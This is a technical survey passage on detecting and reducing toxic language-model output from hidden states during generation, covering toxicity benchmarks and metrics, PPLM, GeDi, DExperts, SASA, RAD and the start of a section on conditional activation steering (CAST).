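# Detecting and preventing toxic text from a language model's hidden states during generation

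## How a model drifts into toxic text and what its hidden states reveal

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word given the words so far, then a decoding program draws one, appends it and runs the model again. Developers train these models on very large collections of web pages, and the models reproduce the abuse in those pages, sometimes even when the prompt contains no abuse. Some methods for preventing this work during generation. They use the numbers that the model computes internally at each step to estimate whether the text is turning abusive, and then alter those numbers, change the odds of the next word or stop the output, all without changing the model's trained parameters.

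### One token at a time

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The decoding program usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Often it draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to about 0.9, a method called nucleus sampling. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to a polite continuation on one run and an insult on the next. Each chosen token then becomes input for every later step.

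Between the input and the logits lies a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *DeStein*, write the step as

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the vector after layer l. a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens through several parallel units called heads, and m(l) comes from a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called the hidden state, and many papers also call it an activation or a representation. In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model used in much of this research, the hidden state has 1,280 entries. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) calls each entry a neuron. A final matrix multiplication converts the last layer's hidden state into logits, so the earlier text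 can affect the choice of the next token only through that one vector.

### From a harmless prompt to a toxic continuation

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) is the standard demonstration that language models can drift into toxic text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 77,000 of the prompts were non-toxic. For each prompt, they drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens from each of five models. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts, and the far larger GPT-3 did so for 50%. For toxic prompts, the figures were 88% and 87%.

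"Toxic" here means that Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave the text a score of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that other people would probably quit the conversation. That covers insults, hate, threats and harassment, but not dangerous instructions in polite language. The definition depends on how readers react, and readers disagree. For the training data in *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted a public comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it so and as non-toxic only if none had, which left disputed comments in neither set. Gehman and colleagues add that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity or uses African American English.

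Some of the prompts that led every model into highly toxic text looked innocent. They contained an opening quotation mark or broke off inside a stock phrase such as "full of". *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from Mistral-7B, a newer model. Given the prompt "So, I'm starting to think she's full", the model continues with "of" and a profanity, and the result scores 0.93 on the paper's toxicity classifier. A filter on user input would not flag this prompt, because the problem arises a token or two later, when a profanity becomes one of the most likely continuations. Once generated, the profanity is part of the context, so the model is in much the same position as if a user had supplied a toxic prompt. Gehman's figures are far worse for toxic prompts.

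These studies report several different measures of toxicity, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a model generates ten continuations for each of two prompts. Three continuations of the first prompt have toxicity scores above 0.5, and the highest is 0.9. The highest score for the second prompt is 0.3.

- The toxicity rate is the share of all continuations that count as toxic: 3 of 20, or 15%.
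- Average maximum toxicity (also "expected maximum toxicity") takes the worst score for each prompt and averages: (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation: 1 of 2, or 50%.

Average maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both tend to rise as researchers draw more continuations per prompt, but the toxicity rate does not. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 48% is therefore compatible with *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026), which found that about 4.2% of GPT-2's single continuations of non-toxic prompts are toxic. If every prompt carried a 4.2% risk, 25 draws would yield at least one toxic text for about 66% of prompts. The observed 48% is lower, which suggests that the risk is concentrated in some prompts, though the comparison is rough because the two studies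 used different subsets.

Perplexity is a proxy for fluency. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of a text. If three tokens receive probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. Liu and colleagues use a larger model to score the altered model's output, which measures how fluent that output is. Fereidouni and colleagues use the altered model to score ordinary Wikipedia sentences, which measures general damage to the model, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable. Low perplexity can also be misleading, because repetitive text is very predictable. For example, one of the detoxified outputs that Singh and colleagues print ends by repeating "I'm a writer" three times.

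How often current models produce toxic text depends on the model and the prompts. Fereidouni and colleagues measured toxicity rates of 6.52% for Gemma-3 4B and 6.42% for Qwen-3 1.7B on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. On non-toxic prompts, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored 20% and 22%, and the instruction-tuned versions about 3% and 5%. (They describe this figure as an average score, so 20% probably means that a typical continuation scored 0.2, well short of toxic, and not that one continuation in five was toxic.) The models in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) seldom produced toxic text, so its toxicity tests drew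 100 outputs per prompt instead of the ten used elsewhere in the paper, and set a very low threshold. Rates can be much higher when the prompts themselves are hostile. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models gave toxic replies to between 34% and 40% of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that disparage minority groups without slurs.

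Further training has made spontaneous toxicity rare in chat models but has not eliminated it. Most experiments on hidden states use base models, which produce toxic text more often.

### The first methods, 2019 to 2021

The earliest well-known attempt, *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), already worked on hidden states. It attached a one-layer toxicity classifier to GPT-2. At each step, the method runs the model forward, gets the classifier's toxicity estimate, and computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the vectors stored for earlier tokens to lower that estimate. It shifts the vectors this way three to ten times before drawing each token, with a second term that keeps the new next-token probabilities close to the original ones. On prompts that an attacker had optimised to trigger racist output, the share of toxic continuations fell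 from 63.6% to 4.6%. On plain prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, it fell for two of three groups and rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

All those passes through the model make PPLM slow. In the 2020 tests by Gehman and colleagues, it took about 14 seconds per generation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone.

Two successors used extra models to change the token probabilities without modifying the hidden states. For *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller model to predict text under either of two labels, such as toxic and non-toxic. Applying Bayes' rule to the two predictions gives the probability that the text would still be non-toxic after each candidate token, for all candidates at once. GeDi raises this probability to a power and multiplies the main model's probability for the token by the result. With a power of 30, which Liu and colleagues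 used when they tested GeDi, a token that leaves the text 99% likely to be non-toxic keeps about 74% of its original probability, and one that leaves it 90% likely keeps about 4%, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

DExperts, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses two extra models: an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. The new probability of a token is proportional to

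P(token) × (P_expert(token) / P_anti-expert(token))^α

where α sets the strength. Suppose the expert gives a word a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert 0.08. The ratio is 1/4, and with α = 2, their setting, the word's weight falls to a sixteenth. The comparison can pick up more than swearwords. In their illustration, after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the toxic model gives more weight to "her" than to "his", and the method moves the odds the other way.

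Liu and colleagues ran all three methods on GPT-2 Large with non-toxic prompts:

| Method | Toxicity probability (25 continuations) | Perplexity of output | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unaltered | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.58 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.276 |
| DExperts (large) | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.334 |

PPLM barely helps here, but Gehman's team found that it cut toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.17. Gehman's team drew only ten continuations per prompt for PPLM and 25 for the unaltered model, which biases the comparison in PPLM's favor. Liu's team also had to retrain the classifier for a larger model. The evidence on how well PPLM works is therefore weaker than the evidence on how slow it is.

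GeDi and DExperts solved most of the speed problem but introduced problems with memory and fluency. DExperts keeps three models in memory, and Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, judged decoding-time methods unsuitable for chatbots because of such memory demands or, in PPLM's case, the delay. Estimates of the slowdown range from two to three times in Liu's own tests to about tenfold in the 2026 replication by Surana and colleagues. Li and colleagues argue that direct changes to token probabilities make text incoherent once the control is strong enough. On a set of prompts that was half toxic, they measured perplexities of 67.6 for GeDi and 74.4 for DExperts, against 27.3 for the unaltered model and 37.8 for their own method, which adds a fixed vector inside the model. Their method took 14% more time than the unaltered model, while DExperts took 246% more.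 These are a competitor's measurements, and DExperts looks much better in the table above. The difference in computation is harder to dispute. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so reading one and adding a vector to it takes a few thousand arithmetic operations, compared with a full pass through a second or third model.

### What the hidden states reveal

Detecting toxicity from hidden states requires the states to differ in some regular way between toxic and non-toxic text. We can expect this at the last layer, where a word's logit is the inner product of the hidden state and a fixed vector for that word. A state that makes a slur likely must therefore point partly towards the slur's vector. Contexts that are about to turn abusive tend to make the same words likely, so their states should point in similar directions. Nothing guarantees this pattern in the middle layers, so we need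 experiments to find out whether it exists there.

Researchers usually test whether toxic and non-toxic hidden states are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides them. This boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in 1,280. If the states are separable, there is a vector w and a number b such that w·h + b is positive for every toxic hidden state h and negative for every non-toxic one. Real data rarely split perfectly, so researchers train a small linear classifier, called a probe, and report how well it does on examples outside its training set. These held-out examples are essential because, with more dimensions than examples, a hyperplane can nearly always separate any two sets, even random ones.

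In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained probes to detect toxicity from the hidden states of Gemma-3-1B. They had the model reply to toxic comments, labelled each reply with a text classifier, averaged the hidden states over the reply's tokens and trained each probe on 500 examples. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic example scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, where 0.5 is chance. After they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, freshly trained probes still reached about 0.96. After they trained it to prefer replies that a text classifier rated less toxic, fresh probes reached only 0.77. Wehner and Fritz call their results noisy, with one run per condition, but the drop suggests that separability can weaken when developers change the model. Because the average over the whole reply includes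 the toxic words themselves, a high AUROC shows that the states register toxicity in finished text, but it is weaker evidence of how early the signal appears.

Separability also varies within a model. Li and colleagues trained a probe on every attention head of GPT-2 Large, using toxic texts generated by the model and GPT-4's polite paraphrases of them. One head in layer 23 separated the two sets well, while one in layer 12 did barely better than chance. Some of the separation may have come from the set-up, since GPT-4 wrote only the non-toxic texts and the researchers put different cue phrases in front of the two sets. The differences between heads are harder to explain that way, and they mean that how well a probe works depends on where in the model it reads.

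A probe may find a direction that predicts toxicity without causing it, an objection Singh and colleagues raise against earlier work. Their method computes which directions in the last hidden state most affect the probability of toxic words, and removes part of the state along those directions. The average toxicity score fell from 50.4% to 31.4% on Mistral-7B, but only from 54.3% to 53.9% on the much smaller GPT-2 Medium. Changing the hidden state therefore changes the behaviour of at least some models, but detecting toxicity well does not guarantee being able to control it.

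### Score, rule and action

Every method in this field can be split into a score, a rule and an action, which makes it easier to see where two methods differ. The score is a number computed from the current hidden state, such as a probe's output or the state's similarity to a known toxic direction. The rule, or gate, determines from the score whether to intervene and how strongly. The action is the intervention itself, which moves the hidden state, reweights the candidate tokens or stops the output.

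Fereidouni and colleagues write the version that moves the state as

h ← h + α · g(h) · v

The steering vector v is the mean hidden state of non-toxic examples minus the mean of toxic ones, so adding it pushes the state towards non-toxic text. The steering strength α sets the size of the push. The gate g(h) lies between 0 and 1. An on/off gate is 1 when the score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, while a graded gate grows with the score. With a threshold of 0.5, an on/off gate gives no push to a state that scores 0.45 and the full push to one that scores 0.55, but a graded gate pushes both by almost the same amount. If g(h) is always 1, the method has no detector and edits every step. PPLM has a score and an action but no gate, since it shifted the stored vectors at every token regardless of the classifier's estimate.

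Some direct evidence suggests that the gate helps. When Singh and colleagues intervened only where a classifier predicted toxicity, Mistral-7B's toxicity score fell to 28.6% with a perplexity of 8.6, compared with 31.4% and 9.2 for the ungated version. The gated version also made larger changes when it did intervene, so the gain is not due to the gate alone. A gate also makes errors, and how much harm they do depends on the action it triggers. Steering a harmless sentence may change a word or nothing at all, but if the gate stops generation instead, the user loses an answer they wanted.

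## SASA: measuring each candidate token's distance from the toxic region

Self-disciplined Autoregressive Sampling (SASA) has a score and an action but no gate. Before each token, it estimates how toxic the text would look after adding each of the most likely candidates, then shifts probability towards those that score as less toxic. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* to work without the extra language models that GeDi and DExperts need. The detector is a single vector, which they compute once from the model's own hidden states.

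### Two clouds and a flat boundary

To build the detector, Ko and colleagues run the model over a large set of labelled comments and record the last layer's hidden state at each comment's final token. Each hidden state is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. They fit one Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, to the non-toxic points and another to the toxic points. A Gaussian has a mean, which is the centre of the cloud of points, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. The two Gaussians have separate means, μ1 for non-toxic and μ2 for toxic, but share one Σ, estimated from how far each point lies from the mean of its own cloud.

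The density of a Gaussian at a hidden state h is proportional to exp(−D²/2), where

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

D is the Mahalanobis distance from h to the mean. It scales distance by how much the hidden states vary in each direction, so a gap of the same size counts for more where they vary little.

To judge which cloud h more probably belongs to, we compare the two densities. The logarithm of their ratio is half the difference between the squared distances, (D2² − D1²)/2. When we multiply this out, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h appears in both squared distances and cancels, because the clouds share Σ. What remains is linear in h:

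(D2² − D1²)/2 = (μ1 − μ2)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − (μ1 + μ2)/2)

Ko and colleagues define w = Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ2)/2 and b = (μ1 + μ2)/2, which gives

w·(h − b) = (D2² − D1²)/4

This is positive exactly when h is closer to the non-toxic mean in Mahalanobis distance. The states where it equals zero form a flat boundary through b, the midpoint between the means. (With a separate covariance for each cloud, the squared terms would not cancel and the boundary would curve.) Dividing by the length of w gives the signed margin,

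m(h) = w·(h − b) / ‖w‖

which is the ordinary distance from h to the boundary, with a plus sign on the non-toxic side and a minus sign on the toxic side.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries. Let the non-toxic mean be (2, 0), the toxic mean (0, 2), and let Σ have variances of 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The model reaches the state (1.5, 2.5). In ordinary distance the state is nearer to the toxic mean, 1.58 against 2.55. But the second entry varies widely in both clouds, so being 2.5 above the non-toxic mean there is unremarkable. Once we divide each squared gap by its variance, the squared distances are

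- to the non-toxic mean, 0.25/1 + 6.25/4 = 1.81
- to the toxic mean, 2.25/1 + 0.25/4 = 2.31

and the state falls on the non-toxic side. Here w is (1, −0.25) and the margin is about 0.12, so the state is only just across the boundary. The simple difference of means, (2, −2), would have put it on the toxic side.

This classifier is linear discriminant analysis. Ko and colleagues call it Bayes optimal, meaning that no other classifier makes fewer errors. That holds only if the hidden states follow two Gaussians with the same covariance, and the paper does not test this assumption.

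### From margins to new probabilities

SASA computes a margin for each candidate token from the hidden state the model would reach if that token came next. The model therefore has to append each candidate and run one more step before it can choose. Doing this for a whole vocabulary would be very slow, so Ko and colleagues adjust only the candidates that survive nucleus sampling. Looking ahead may help SASA detect toxicity earlier. In the earlier example of "she's full", a margin computed after the harmless "of" could already reflect the profanity likely to follow.

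A softmax then turns the margins into shares that sum to 1. Call the share of candidate i s_i, its original probability r_i and its new probability p_i. Ko and colleagues choose the new probabilities to maximise

Σ p_i s_i − (1/β) Σ p_i log(p_i / r_i)

The first sum is large when the new distribution favours candidates with good margins. The paper calls it the expected margin, though it averages the shares rather than the margins. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new distribution equals the original and grows as they become more different. The steering strength β sets how much divergence is acceptable for a given gain in the first sum.

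The solution takes two lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero:

s_i − (1/β)(log(p_i / r_i) + 1) + λ = 0

Hence log(p_i / r_i) equals β·s_i plus a constant that is the same for every candidate, and p_i is proportional to r_i·exp(β·s_i). In terms of logits, this is

p = Softmax(logit + β · Softmax(margin))

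If two candidates have margins of +1 and −1 and original probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70, the softmax of the margins gives them shares of 0.88 and 0.12. With β = 1, the first candidate's weight is 0.30 × e^0.88 = 0.72 and the second's is 0.70 × e^0.12 = 0.79. After rescaling, the first candidate's probability rises from 0.30 to about 0.48.

The proof of optimality is limited in two ways. It works for any score in place of s_i, so it supports the way SASA combines score and probability but doesn't show that s_i is a good measure of toxicity. It also covers only one token at a time, so a series of individually optimal choices might not produce the least toxic sentence for a given loss of fluency.

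### Why β runs from 10 to 500

A β of 1 would do almost nothing in practice. No share can exceed 1, so at β = 1 the method can change the odds between two candidates by a factor of 2.7 at most, and usually by far less because many candidates split the total. If 20 candidates have equal margins except for one that is better by 0.1, that candidate's share is 0.055 and the others have 0.050 each. Its odds against any other candidate then improve by about 5% with β = 10 and almost fourteenfold with β = 500. Ko and colleagues test values from 10 to 500.

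The SASA paper gives two examples of the effect. After a hostile prompt that ends "I wish you", nucleus sampling leaves "die" among the candidates with a probability of 0.03. "Die" has the worst margin of the candidates, and SASA cuts its probability to 0.003. The second example also starts from a toxic prompt, but the candidates are "and", "even", "as", "so" and "which". SASA raises the probability of "even" from 0.04 to 0.99 and cuts that of "and" from 0.58 to almost zero. None of the five words is offensive, so the detector must be responding either to the text each word seems to lead to or to some feature of the hidden states unrelated to toxicity, and the example doesn't show which.

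### The comments behind the vector

The labelled texts come from a public Jigsaw dataset of about two million comments, each with a toxicity label between 0 and 1. Ko and colleagues count a comment as non-toxic only if its label is exactly 0, which gives 1,401,758 non-toxic comments and 597,754 toxic ones. A comment counts as toxic even if only one annotator rated it toxic. Liu and colleagues left such disputed comments out for DExperts. The vector w therefore separates comments that at least one annotator rated toxic from the rest, which is a weaker contrast than between abusive and civil text.

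Accuracy levels off at around 500,000 comments, so the fit does not need more. IBM's *SASA*, a public implementation with a demonstration, lets users choose the number of comments, save the vector and reuse it at any β, with β = 0 giving ordinary decoding. The demonstration uses 100 comments on the smallest GPT-2, whose hidden state has 768 entries. A covariance matrix estimated from so few points has no inverse in 768 dimensions, so the formula for w needs a numerical substitute for the inverse, and the resulting vector is likely to be poor. The printed outputs are also single random draws, so they can differ even when the settings are equivalent. The run at β = 0 opens with an accusation of rape, while the ordinary run does not.

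Even in the full-size version, the vector comes from the last tokens of finished comments, but SASA applies it in the middle of sentences, where hidden states may be different.

### RAD, the same formula with a separate judge

The main rival in these experiments handles this last problem directly. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, proposed a method called RAD that trains a separate small model, GPT-2 Small, to rate text. They train it on the same Jigsaw comments with the original graded labels, and they penalise its errors after every token of a comment, with more weight on later tokens. The reward model therefore learns to judge unfinished text. At each step it gives each of the 20 or 50 likeliest candidates a reward ρ between 0 and 1, and the new distribution is

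p = Softmax(logit + β · ρ)

RAD uses the same formula as SASA with a different score. Ko and colleagues say the formula was developed for RAD without a theoretical justification, but their proof also covers RAD's rewards.

RAD's rewards have a ceiling, so plainly harmless candidates all get similar rewards near the top of the scale, and the reweighting barely changes their relative probabilities. SASA's margins have no ceiling, so the reweighting can strongly favor one harmless candidate over another. For example, two candidates with margins of +10 and +8 are both far inside the non-toxic region, but the softmax gives them shares of 0.88 and 0.12, the same as it would for margins of +1 and −1.

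RAD reduces toxicity less on LLaMA models than on GPT-2. With β = 100, it cut average maximum toxicity from 0.384 to 0.148 on GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.338 to 0.221 on LLaMA 7B. RAD's reward model splits text into GPT-2's tokens, while LLaMA models split text differently, and Deng and Raffel believe this mismatch distorts the rewards. SASA avoids this problem because it uses the hidden states of the model it steers.

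### Results on ordinary and challenging prompts

Ko and colleagues use 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and its "challenging" subset, which reliably led older models to produce toxic text. They draw 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and compute perplexity with a larger model of the same family. The table gives average maximum toxicity and perplexity, with β = 500 for both methods.

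| Model and prompts | Toxicity, unaltered | Toxicity, RAD | Toxicity, SASA | Perplexity, unaltered | Perplexity, RAD | Perplexity, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 0.327 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 6.62 | 10.05 | 12.12 |
| GPT-2 Large, challenging | 0.883 | 0.383 | 0.267 | 6.88 | 10.26 | 15.40 |
| Llama-2-7B, non-toxic | 0.323 | 0.143 | 0.101 | 5.14 | 6.41 | 7.59 |
| Llama-2-7B, challenging | 0.870 | 0.481 | 0.426 | 5.28 | 7.33 | 7.20 |

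Toxicity probability also fell under SASA, from 0.191 to 0.008 for GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts and from 0.974 to 0.447 for Llama-2-7B on challenging ones. Even at the highest setting, nearly half of the challenging prompts still led Llama-2-7B to produce at least one toxic output in 25 attempts.

SASA has lower toxicity in every row, but the same β does not mean the same amount of interference, so comparing the methods at similar toxicity is fairer. On GPT-2 Large, RAD is clearly better. With non-toxic prompts, it reaches a toxicity of 0.184 at a perplexity of 7.54, while SASA reaches 0.191 at 10.16. With challenging prompts, RAD reaches 0.438 at 9.32, and SASA reaches 0.433 at 13.64. The gap is narrower on Llama-2-7B, where mismatched tokens handicap RAD. With non-toxic prompts, RAD reaches 0.143 at 6.41, and SASA reaches 0.146 at 7.34. With challenging prompts, the two are close, and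 SASA is better only at the strongest settings.

SASA's best result is on an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On challenging prompts, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.727 to 0.234 and toxicity probability from 0.892 to 0.171. Most of the reduction was already present at β = 100, where an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024), reports a toxicity probability of 0.208. At a perplexity of about 7.4, SASA's average maximum toxicity was 0.283 and RAD's was 0.408. RAD's tokenizer problem may explain part of that gap. Ko and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of aligned models carry more information about toxicity. This is possible, but they do not measure it, and the small experiment by Wehner and Fritz suggests the opposite, because probes became less accurate after training against toxicity.

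SASA also reduced toxicity more than RAD on two other prompt collections, again with Llama-2-7B and β = 500. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.468 to 0.142 with SASA and to 0.264 with RAD. SASA also had lower perplexity there, 6.3 compared with 10.5 for RAD. On the first 1,000 prompts of BOLD, a set of mostly harmless sentence openings, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.214 to 0.023 with SASA and to 0.050 with RAD.

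SASA also raised perplexity more than DExperts did relative to the unaltered GPT-2 Large, by 83% compared with 27%, which undercuts the claim by Ko and colleagues that SASA's text is among the most fluent of all methods. They compared SASA's perplexity of 12.12 with much higher figures for DExperts and GeDi from 2021 tests by Liu and colleagues. Those scores aren't directly comparable, because the unaltered model scored 25.45 in Liu's tests and 6.62 in Ko's.

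### Time, memory and the toxicity that remains

On GPT-2 Large, generation took 2.1 hours without intervention, 2.9 hours with SASA and 5.5 hours with RAD. On Llama-2-7B, the times were 2.9, 3.1 and 5.6 hours. Ko and colleagues say they ran these tests without reusing earlier computations. That reuse is the main source of RAD's efficiency, so RAD can run faster than these times suggest. Deng and Raffel estimated RAD's computation by counting arithmetic operations, with 20 candidates per step. RAD needed 3.4 times as much computation as ordinary decoding for GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much for LLaMA 65B, because the reward model stays small while the main model grows.

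SASA runs its look-ahead through the main model, so evaluating 20 candidates takes roughly 20 times the arithmetic, whatever the model's size. The measured slowdown on Llama-2-7B was only 7%, probably because graphics processors can evaluate a batch of candidates almost as fast as one. A server already busy with many users' requests would have less spare capacity for this. SASA also needed slightly more memory than RAD on Llama-2-7B, 17.3 GB against 16.7 GB.

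Most of what SASA fails to remove is swearing. On challenging prompts with Llama-2-7B, the rate of threats fell from 0.308 to 0.024 and that of identity attacks from 0.249 to 0.017, but profanity fell only from 0.929 to 0.38. In one failure that Ko and colleagues print, the prompt describes automated voices "that don't give a", and the model completes the phrase with a swearword. SASA can only reweight the candidates that nucleus sampling keeps, so it can't prevent swearing when a stock phrase leaves only swearwords among them.

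Adding a ban on 403 words to SASA lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.20 to 19.66.

### An independent re-test

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) ran Ko's code as a baseline for a competing method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. Their results depend heavily on temperature, the number by which the decoding program divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while at 0.1 a candidate token that was twice as likely as another becomes about a thousand times as likely.

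At temperature 1, they reproduced the GPT-2 Large result on challenging prompts almost exactly. With β = 100, average maximum toxicity was 0.448 and perplexity was 13.57, compared with 0.433 and 13.64 in the original paper. RAD did better on both measures, at 0.366 and 12.22. On Qwen3-4B, a newer model that Ko's team had not tried, SASA reduced toxicity only slightly, from 0.589 to 0.558, while RAD reduced it to 0.481.

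At temperature 0.1, SASA barely reduced toxicity for most models. On GPT-2 Large, toxicity went from 0.591 to 0.579 at β = 100 and to 0.557 at β = 500. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that the distribution is so concentrated on one token at this temperature that SASA's adjustments cannot shift it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because RAD uses the same formula and cut toxicity to 0.134 at the same temperature with β = 100. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, SASA at β = 500 raised perplexity from 3.54 to 6.42 but only lowered toxicity from 0.572 to 0.546. SASA was evidently changing the choice of tokens, but the replacements were hardly less toxic, which suggests a problem with the learned direction as well. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, where toxicity fell from 0.547 to 0.283 but perplexity rose from 3.36 to 11.77.

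This is a serious practical limit because deployed chat systems commonly use low temperatures. SASA's good result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also lacks independent confirmation, because the re-test did not include an instruction-tuned Llama.

### What it costs to have no trigger

SASA uses only the direction w from its classifier, not the classifier's decision about whether a candidate is toxic. The midpoint b adds the same amount to every candidate's margin, and a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so b has no effect on the new probabilities. Moving the boundary, for example to allow for the unequal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, would therefore not change the text SASA generates. At every step, even in harmless text, SASA favours the candidates that lie further along w.

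This is the most likely reason that perplexity on non-toxic prompts rose from 6.62 to 12.12 for GPT-2 Large. The probability that the larger model assigned to a typical token fell from about 15% to about 8%. Some increase in perplexity is unavoidable when a method steers away from toxic continuations that had a high probability under the original model. But without any intervention, 81% of these prompts produced no toxic text in 25 attempts, so most of the changes must have been to text that didn't need them. RAD, which also acts at every step, more than halved the number of prompts with toxic continuations at β = 50, while perplexity rose only to 6.94. SASA's perplexity at the same β was 10.16, and the lack of a ceiling on its margins would produce such a difference.

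Most of the rise in perplexity comes at low values of β. Perplexity reaches 11.12 at β = 100 and gains only one more point by β = 500. By then SASA is probably taking the candidate with the best margin at nearly every step, and nucleus sampling limits how unlikely that candidate can be. If so, the 25 continuations of a prompt become very similar. This alone lowers average maximum toxicity, because the worst of 25 near-copies is about as toxic as any one of them. Ko and colleagues do not report how varied their outputs are, but three of the nine SASA continuations in their main set of examples, generated at β = 50, contain "It's not", two of them twice. Deng and Raffel measured variety for RAD on LLaMA 7B and found that the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.81 to 0.69 at β = 500.

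Saglam and Kalogerias re-tested SASA with Llama 3.1 8B on the full BOLD set at temperature 0.1. The unaltered model had an average maximum toxicity of 0.044, so there was almost no toxicity to remove. With SASA at β = 500, average maximum toxicity was 0.047, and perplexity rose from 3.79 to 8.23.

Ko and colleagues mention that SASA could act only once every few tokens, which would save time but would skip steps regardless of their content. They did not test a gate that leaves the probabilities alone whenever the margin of the text so far is comfortably positive. Such a gate would be easy to add, because the model has already computed the text's hidden state, and one inner product with w would give the margin. With this gate, the position of the boundary would start to matter.

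## CAST: switching an intervention on when a similarity score crosses a threshold

Unlike SASA, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) first tests whether to intervene. It computes a score from the hidden states while the model processes the prompt, and compares the score with a threshold. Only if the test is positive does CAST add a steering vector to the hidden states at every later step. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to make chat models refuse harmful requests, which include hate speech and requests for insults but extend beyond toxic language. The model is also meant to decline to answer rather than continue more politely.

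In the earlier formula for gated steering, CAST's g(h) is an on/off gate and v is a vector that induces refusal.

### One vector to detect and one to act

Lee and colleagues call v the behaviour vector. To find it, they took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests to language models. They combined each instruction with 100 pairs of opening words for a reply, one refusing ("Sorry I can't") and one complying ("Sure! Let me"), giving 10,000 contrasting pairs. They ran these texts through the model and averaged the hidden states over the opening words only. Both texts in a pair contain the same instruction, so they differ mainly in refusal.

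The condition vector, c, is used to detect content that should trigger the refusal. To build one for harmful requests in general, the team had a language model write 4,050 prompts in 45 categories of harm, and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. This time they averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt.

The remaining steps are the same for both vectors. At each layer, CAST subtracts the mean of all the examples and takes the first principal component, the direction in which the examples vary most. This direction separates the two groups only if the difference between them is the largest source of variation. Suppose the group means lie 4 units apart along one axis, and each group has a variance of 1 around its own mean. The total variance along that axis is 2² + 1 = 5. If prompt length produces a variance of 6 along another axis, the first component will follow length instead.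 SASA's vector avoids this problem because its formula uses the labels and divides by the variation within each group.

### How a prompt gets its score

The score, s, is the cosine similarity between the hidden state h and its projection onto c, the part of h that lies along c. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The projection is

proj(h) = (c·h / c·c) c

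and substituting it into the definition of cosine similarity gives

s = |c·h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖)

The score is therefore the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. If c is (1, 0), the state (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a score of 3/5 = 0.6. The state (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, although it points the opposite way along c. In practice, Lee and colleagues apply tanh to the projection before computing the score, which compresses large entries into the range from −1 to 1. This barely changes small entries and does not restore the sign of the cosine.

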